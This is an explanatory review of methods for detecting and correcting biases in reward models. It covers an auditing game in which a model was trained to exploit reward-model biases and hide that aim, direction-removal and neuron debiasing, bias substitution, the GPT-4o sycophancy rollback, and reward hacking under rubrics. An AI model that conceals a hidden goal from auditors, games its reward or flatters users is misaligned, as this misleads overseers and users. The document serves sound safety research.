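Biases in a reward model may also show up in the behaviour of a language model trained against it. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that Marks and others ran earlier that year to practise detecting such behaviour. The organisers trained a language model to exploit reward model biases and conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model, and the methods the teams developed informed later audits of production models.

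The biases in the game were fictional. The model had been trained on synthetic documents describing 52 of them, including one that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and left five biases out of the later training stages. Their version exploited those five as well, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models.

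An automated interviewer could get this model to mention the biases before its training in concealment, but almost never afterwards, even when the interviewer knew what to look for. Examining the model's internals worked better. One sparse autoencoder feature was active when the model showed planted habits such as adding film recommendations or needless decimal places. But that feature is also active on chemistry and other technical text, and nobody tested whether it would have led an auditor to the hidden aim.

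*Diff Mining* (2026) describes a method that picks out words using the changes fine-tuning makes to a model's scores for possible next words. On a model with the 52 planted biases, it picked out "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that features in another of the biases, among others. Several of the top results were "AI", which fits the common theme.

A developer with access to the real reward model has an easier task than the teams did, because the model can score any pair of answers and has not been trained to conceal anything.

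### Removing a direction from the internal state

Once a cue is known, a developer can try to remove its influence from the finished reward model. *One Bias After Another* does this with the reward model's *internal state* h, the list of numbers that the network computes just before it produces the score. The researchers take answers with the cue and answers without it, and find the direction in which their average states differ:

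p = (average h with the cue − average h without it), scaled to length 1.

They then remove the part of every state that lies along this direction:

h′ = h − α(p·h)p,

where α is the strength of the correction, usually 1. The network computes the score from h′ instead of h.

Suppose the state has only two numbers, one that rises with verbosity and one that rises with correctness, and the reward is the second minus half the first. A verbose correct answer with state (4, 3) scores 1, while a concise wrong answer with state (1, 2) scores 1.5. If p is (1, 0), removing it sets the first number to zero, so the correct answer now scores 3 and the wrong one 2. If the first number had also carried information about correctness, the correction would have deleted that too.

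The researchers tested four recent reward models and one from 2023 based on the older DeBERTa network. The correction worked well for expressions of uncertainty. Before it, starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average. Afterwards, no model lost more than 1.8 points. The models still tended to score the direct version higher for answers that they ranked correctly.

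Applying the correction at full strength can make a reward model worse. In a related test, the researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured how well the reward model's preferred label matched its own accuracy. For one Skywork model, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 after the correction. For another, it fell from 0.35 to 0.13, probably because its preference for a confident label had been partly justified. Applying the correction at half strength left the second model's correlation unchanged.

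### Overcorrection in released reward models

*One Bias After Another* used school maths questions to test for length bias, since a solution can be longer without being any less correct. A language model wrote a correct and an incorrect solution to each question, of about 170 and 180 words, and then expanded the correct one to about 480 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one:

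| Reward model | Concise correct, before | Concise correct, after correction | Verbose correct, before | Verbose correct, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

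The DeBERTa model shows the classic bias toward long answers. It couldn't distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, and seemed accurate only when the correct solution was longer. The four recent models were 7 to 25 points less accurate when the correct solution was verbose. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected.

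The correction narrowed the gap for all five models. For DeBERTa, it did so by lowering accuracy on verbose solutions by 37 points, none of which had reflected skill at maths.

On RewardBench 2, which covers many kinds of prompt, however, the recent models' scores still rose with length (correlations between 0.27 and 0.47). The maths correction slightly increased these correlations, and the increase was clear for the AllenAI model (from 0.37 to 0.44). Longer answers may often deserve a higher score on those prompts, but a correction that suits maths might still be wrong for other topics.

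Removing the length direction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. DeBERTa and the AllenAI model lost the most, about 2 points each. The researchers conclude that accuracy did not degrade significantly, but their statistical test only ruled out a loss of more than 5 points, which is as large as the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard.

They also had each reward model pick the best of 64 solutions to new maths questions. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, and the other four models' accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. The correction seems to matter most when a reward model has a strong bias or when the candidate answers differ greatly in length.

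### Why is sycophancy harder to remove?

The same method failed when the cue was agreement with the user. The researchers added the user's own suggestion to each question ("I think the answer is ...") and looked at two cases. In the harmful case, the reward model had ranked the answers correctly without the suggestion, and the user suggested a wrong answer. In the helpful case, the reward model had been wrong and the user was right. These are the results on BigBench, a varied collection of reasoning and knowledge tasks, before and after removing the direction for agreement:

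| Reward model | Follows a wrong suggestion | Follows a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 68.7% → 64.6% | 41.2% → 34.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 54.5% → 30.2% | 65.9% → 26.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 36.5% → 16.0% | 57.0% → 16.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 55.4% → 52.4% | 78.0% → 19.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.5% → 17.7% | 35.9% → 16.0% |

The correction reduced useful agreement as well as harmful agreement in every model. In the AllenAI model, useful agreement fell by 58 points and harmful agreement by 3. On maths questions, that model followed wrong suggestions more often after the correction (88.7%) than before it (75.6%).

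A likely reason is that the reward model's internal state represents both kinds of agreement in much the same way. A linear classifier trained to tell them apart had an AUC of only 0.49 to 0.77. Agreement is also reasonable evidence when the model has no information about the correct answer, because users are sometimes right. The model needs to rely on such information when it has any, and deleting a direction can't train it to do that.

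*One Bias After Another* puts sensitivity to a language model's writing style in the same category. All five reward models tended to give higher scores to answers typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

### Correcting single neurons

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, intervene earlier in the network and on five cues at once: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold type, and words shared with the prompt. They used 500 examples to find the neurons whose activity correlated most strongly with each cue, positively or negatively. Whenever the reward model scores an answer, the method replaces each of these neurons' activity with its median over the 500 examples. These neurons then have the same activity for both answers in a pair, so they can no longer make the scores differ because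 of length, bold type or the other cues.

The method changed 1.7% of the neurons in one reward model (GRM) and 0.085% in another (FsfairX), most of them in early layers. Shinoda and colleagues compared it with simply subtracting 0.001 points per character. These are the results for FsfairX on RewardBench:

| | Preferred answer is longer | Preferred answer is shorter | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
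| No correction | 95.1% | 77.9% | 86.7% |
| Neuron correction | 95.3% | 78.0% | 86.8% |
| Length penalty | 93.5% | 85.1% | 89.7% |

The researchers emphasise that their method avoids the trade-off between the first two columns, but it does so mainly because it hardly changed anything. The length penalty lost 1.7 points in one column, gained 7.2 in the other, and was more accurate overall. When FsfairX labelled new preference pairs, it chose the longer answer 63.2% of the time without the neuron correction and 63.4% with it. The effect was larger for GRM, where the method changed far more neurons and the share fell from 54.9% to 51.7%.

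Even so, language models trained on the corrected labels had length-adjusted win rates 0.4 to 4.4 points higher on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares answers.

### Choosing corrections for each dataset

*BiasReducer* edits only the last step of the reward model, where the score is a weighted sum of the internal state, r = w·h plus a constant. For such a model, removing a direction p from h is the same as changing the weights, because

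w·(h − α(p·h)p) = (w − α(w·p)p)·h.

The method has the same form as the projection, but it finds the direction differently and adjusts the strength for each cue. It starts from seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. A sparse autoencoder learns one number z for each, using measurements such as word counts and, for most attributes, answers rewritten to have more or less of it. The direction C is the covariance between h and z over a large set of answers, and the edited weights are

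w′ = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C.

At λ = 1, the edited reward no longer correlates with z over those answers. As with the marginal penalty for classifiers, the edit can also remove credit for good content that tends to appear in longer answers.

For each attribute, the method uses the λ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than 2 points. On a new dataset, it ranks the attributes by how strongly they seem to affect the scores and applies up to four edits. This step needs answers but no preference labels, and about 100 answer pairs were usually enough to choose the edits.

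The table shows average accuracy for five reward models. The second column is for further training with answers from other prompts, the method of Liu and colleagues:

| | No correction | Further training | One edit | Up to four edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.7% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 48.5% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.0% | 73.9% |

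The gains are much larger than those from the neuron correction, but the tests favour strong corrections. Arena-StyleConflict contains only pairs in which people rejected an answer that was at least 30% longer and had at least as much formatting, so a reward model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%. The better answer in RM-Bench-Hard also always has the plainer style.

The rule for choosing λ may also lead to overcorrection, since values above 1 reverse the correlation with the cue instead of removing it. For two of the five reward models, the chosen edit gained about four times as much on Arena-StyleConflict as the same edit at λ = 1, which suggests that the chosen λ was well above 1. The 2-point limit gives some protection, but a reward model could stay within it and still penalise long answers where length is useful.

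In a small test of policy training, the edited reward largely prevented answers from getting longer, as intended. A 4-billion-parameter language model's answers averaged 274 words before training, 331 after training with the original reward, and 285 after training with the edited reward. A separate language model rated the quality of the answers slightly higher after training with the edited reward than with the original (4.5 against 4.3 out of 10).

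*BiasReducer* can choose only among its seven attributes, so it has no edit for triple spaces. A developer could combine it with the search by Wang and colleagues, which produces pairs of answers with and without each new cue. A projection needs only such pairs to estimate a direction. The developer would still need to check that each direction is safe to remove, as the results on sycophancy show.

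## What happens when a language model is trained against a corrected reward?

A policy learns to write whatever answers score well. If a correction makes long answers less rewarding, training moves the policy towards whatever else the reward model scores highly. The resulting answers may be unlike any that the developers used to test the correction.

### A length penalty and three possible answers

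Suppose a user asks a factual question and the policy can give one of three answers. The padded answer is correct but repetitive. The careful answer is correct and mentions a point of doubt. The blunt answer is wrong but sounds certain. The table shows invented rewards before and after a penalty for each 100 tokens (words or parts of words):

| Answer | Tokens | Original reward | Penalty of 0.6 | Penalty of 1 |
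|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded, correct | 250 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Careful, correct | 150 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Blunt, wrong | 50 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 4.7 |

The smaller penalty works as intended, because the careful answer now scores highest. The larger penalty puts the blunt answer first, although the reward model originally ranked it last.

The effect on the policy also depends on the model it started as. Training with a KL penalty of strength β has a known best solution:

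new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β).

Suppose β is 0.1 and the starting model gives the padded answer 50% of the time, the careful one 45% and the blunt one 5%. With the original reward, the trained model gives the padded answer 99% of the time. With the larger penalty, it gives the careful answer 55% of the time and the blunt one 45%. But if the starting model gives the blunt answer only 0.1% of the time and the careful one 49.9%, training with the larger penalty produces the careful answer 98% of the time. A developer who tests the corrected reward on a fixed set of answers gets the same result for both starting models.

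*Bias substitution* occurs when a policy shifts from a cue the reward has been corrected for to another that is still rewarded, here from length to confidence. Similarly, a classifier with one shortcut neutralised is still wrong wherever another shortcut misleads it.

### What can a correction do?

*Reward Bias Substitution* gives a general description of such corrections. The developer takes a fixed set of prompts and answers, called the *audit distribution*, and fits the reward as a weighted sum of measured cues plus a remainder. If g is the weight on length, then

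corrected reward = original reward − g × length.

Repeating the fit on the audit distribution now gives length a weight of zero and leaves the other cues' weights unchanged. The weights can differ when the fit is repeated on the trained policy's answers, and length can then have a non-zero weight.

To classify the result, the researchers compare a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward:

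| True quality of the answers | Other nuisance cues unchanged | Another nuisance cue changed |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Success | Contaminated success |
| The same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Lower | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The right-hand column counts changes in either direction, so it includes cases where another nuisance cue became less common. The outcome can also depend on the audit distribution. A weight estimated from answers that people rated may differ from one estimated from answers that a language model rated, and the two corrections can fall in different cells of the table.

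### Why can't tests on fixed answers tell the outcomes apart?

The paper proves that the same reward model, correction and audit distribution can lead to success, contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection, depending only on the starting model. Every score a developer could compute on the audit distribution is the same in all four cases, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in it.

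The proof describes each answer by three numbers, which can stand for length, confidence and quality. The original reward is their sum, and the correction removes length. In the starting model's answers, each number has a normal distribution with variance 1. Training shifts the average of each number by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. Removing length from the reward therefore changes average confidence by

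−(correlation of length with confidence) / β,

and the same formula applies to quality. With β = 1, four starting models give these results:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
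| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The published proof uses +0.5 where the first column has −0.5, so confidence falls in the proof's two middle cases. The argument works with either sign, but only −0.5 gives substitution in the ordinary sense.

The theorem assumes bounded rewards, cues that don't duplicate one another, training that reaches the best solution exactly, and audit answers that don't come from the starting model. If the audit answers do come from the starting model and β is known, a developer can weight each answer by exp(reward / β) to estimate what the trained policy will do. This estimate is unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely gives.

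The theorem shows that audits can fail but doesn't establish how often. The paper also cites an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.61 to 0.75 with the performance of the resulting policies. Audits are informative, but a developer can't rely on them alone.

Many audits also miss changes in the scale of the scores, because they count only which of two answers scores higher. Halving every score leaves those rankings unchanged, but it has the same effect on training as doubling β, so the policy stays closer to its starting model. A correction that shrinks the scores may therefore seem to help only because it weakens training.

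However, the researchers show that a developer can identify the outcome by measuring true quality and all the other nuisance cues in the answers of both trained policies. This follows almost directly from how they define the outcomes, but it is hard to find a good measure of true quality and a complete list of cues. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with two different starting models. Even then, the test can rule out substitution only among the cues it measures.

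### An experiment with a length penalty

To look for substitution in practice, the researchers trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 language model against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens, and trained four policies with different random seeds at each strength. They tested the policies on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions, and on TriviaQA, where a model answers factual questions in its own words. On TriviaQA, the policy also had to state how likely its answer was to be right.

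| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUC of confidence for correct answers | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The strongest penalty shortened answers by 34 tokens and lowered TriviaQA accuracy by 15 points, while MMLU accuracy barely changed. Stated confidence rose by 4 points and became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Training without a penalty caused none of this damage. The size of the TriviaQA drop is uncertain, because the 95% interval for accuracy under the strongest penalty runs from 29% to 52%.

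The researchers classify this as harmful substitution, from length to confidence. That is plausible because *One Bias After Another* found that reward models give lower scores to correct answers that express doubt, and expressing doubt also takes extra words. But confidence rose much less than accuracy fell, and the researchers didn't test whether the reward for confidence caused the change. Overcorrection could explain much of the result. At the strongest penalty, cutting 34 tokens raises the reward by 2.7 points, which in the Bradley–Terry model raises an answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to 94%. Under either explanation, a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the correction a success.

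Sycophancy didn't change significantly. When a user questioned their initially correct answers, the policies abandoned 58% of them under the weakest length penalty, 65% under the middle one and 60% under the strongest. A length penalty could still encourage other kinds of sycophancy. In 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be at fault, those that took the writer's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after accounting for the model and the post.

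### How do published corrections perform?

*Reward Bias Substitution* also tests two published length corrections by having five reward models pick the best of 64 answers to each prompt. One correction estimates how reward varies with length across all prompts and subtracts that curve. On AlpacaEval, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across the pooled answers, but slightly increased it from 0.10 to 0.12 among answers to the same prompt. The same-prompt correlation matters more for choosing an answer, because the reward model only compares answers to the same prompt.

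According to a judge that adjusts for length, two reward models picked better answers with this correction, two picked worse ones and one showed no clear change. The other correction, which projects the length direction out of the reward model's internal state, improved the choices of four reward models and worsened those of the fifth. Most of these differences were small.

The researchers then surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward biases. To certify a success, a work had to report how the correction changed the true quality of the policy's answers, and how it changed other nuisance cues from a stated list. None of them did both:

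- Five showed lower quality in at least one setting, two of them only when the researchers ran new tests.
- Twelve reported higher quality but didn't measure enough other cues.
- Thirteen didn't isolate the effect of the correction on the quality of a policy's answers.

A correction can work even if nobody has certified it by this standard. Liu and colleagues trained a policy using their reward model, which had been trained on answers borrowed from other prompts. The policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, and its answers became shorter. This is good evidence of improvement, although the judge could share a bias with the reward model.

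### Are cues that developers design out early any safer?

The theorem covers a correction applied to an existing reward, but the policy's training depends only on the scores. If rebalancing the data or editing preference pairs produced the same corrected reward as subtraction, the four starting models would produce the same four outcomes. Designing out a cue therefore does not by itself protect against substitution.

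The formal proof doesn't cover every early correction. Some developers correct for length by changing the data or the training objective in direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The researchers expect their negative result to extend to these methods but don't prove it. The positive result does apply to them, because it requires only the policies' answers.

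Early corrections such as length balancing can also make policies worse. In experiments by Singhal and colleagues, automated judges preferred policies trained with balanced data to standard ones 57% of the time on the technical forum data, but only 44% on RLCD. When Bu and colleagues tried length balancing, the resulting policy won 25% of its comparisons with the standard policy and lost 45%. Its answers averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before reinforcement learning, so the correction was probably too strong.

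Early and late corrections can still differ in how they affect the reward's reliance on other cues. Subtracting length from a finished reward leaves its weights on other cues unchanged on the audit distribution, but retraining can change all of them. The retrained reward may rely more on another cue, or less on several at once.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting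 sycophancy.

Test results before the release were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published earlier that week, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

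OpenAI had not been trying to correct a cue, so this was not strictly bias substitution. Its tests included trials with real users as well as a fixed set of answers. They failed to catch the sycophancy because nobody measured it separately and the main sign of quality was user approval, which sycophancy can increase. Testing the policy's own answers is therefore not enough if the measure of quality shares the reward's bias. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. It didn't publish measurements of how much each change had contributed to the sycophancy.

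### Do rubrics avoid the problem?

Some developers replace a single overall score with a *rubric*, a list of criteria for each prompt. A language model called a *verifier* checks which criteria an answer meets. If every criterion describes something desirable,

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria.

For a question about chest pain, a rubric might give 5 points for advising the user to call an ambulance, 3 for listing warning signs and 2 for asking about medication. An answer that does the first two earns 8 of the 10 points, a score of 0.8.

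Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on medical and science questions. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters, using either a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the verifier had just started to count as met, and measured how many of them a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected:

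| Verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The verifiers gave credit for answers that met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or merely covered the right topic. A better verifier greatly reduced these errors.

Training with the strong verifier didn't fix the rubric itself. When the panel of three models judged medical answers using the rubric, it preferred the policy trained with the strong verifier on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the starting model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

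A likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded an answer for containing something, while only 8.6% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. During training, answers became much longer and made more claims, including more false ones. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and the judges of overall quality were language models, which may rate brevity more highly than patients do.

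Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. With the weak verifier, the gap between the two likelihoods stopped shrinking partway through training, at about the time the panel's scores peaked. With the strong verifier, the gap kept shrinking, even though judges without the rubric preferred the starting model. The measure can therefore reveal a weak verifier but not an incomplete rubric.

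### Is length the cause under rubrics?

Penalising length may not repair a rubric that rewards too much content. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that a variant with answers 42% shorter scored no better on appropriateness. A stronger KL penalty restored appropriateness only by keeping the policy close to the untrained model. The paper's proposed method groups related criteria into protocols instead of adding up separate points. Under the same length limit, answers from this method beat those from ordinary rubric training in 83% of decided comparisons in medicine and 79% in science.

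Another option is to reward answers for leaving out unnecessary content. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, require each part of an answer to be necessary and factually correct, in addition to covering the rubric. On one medical dataset, this raised the policy's win rate against its starting model from 10.6% to 68.0%. Answers became shorter and covered about as much of the rubric as before. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a simpler method that omits a random share of the criteria at every training step, so that a fixed template is less likely to earn a high reward. It also reports that exploitation of the reward begins late in training.

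Outcome rewards, which depend only on the final result, have a different weakness. A program can often check a maths answer without favouring any length or style, but the check ignores the rest of the response. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model trained with an outcome reward gave shorter and shorter responses, until they shrank to almost nothing and contained no reasoning. With rubric rewards but no length penalty, responses grew until training became unstable. Using both the rubric and the penalty kept length steady, but steady length alone doesn't rule out that the model moved to another cue.
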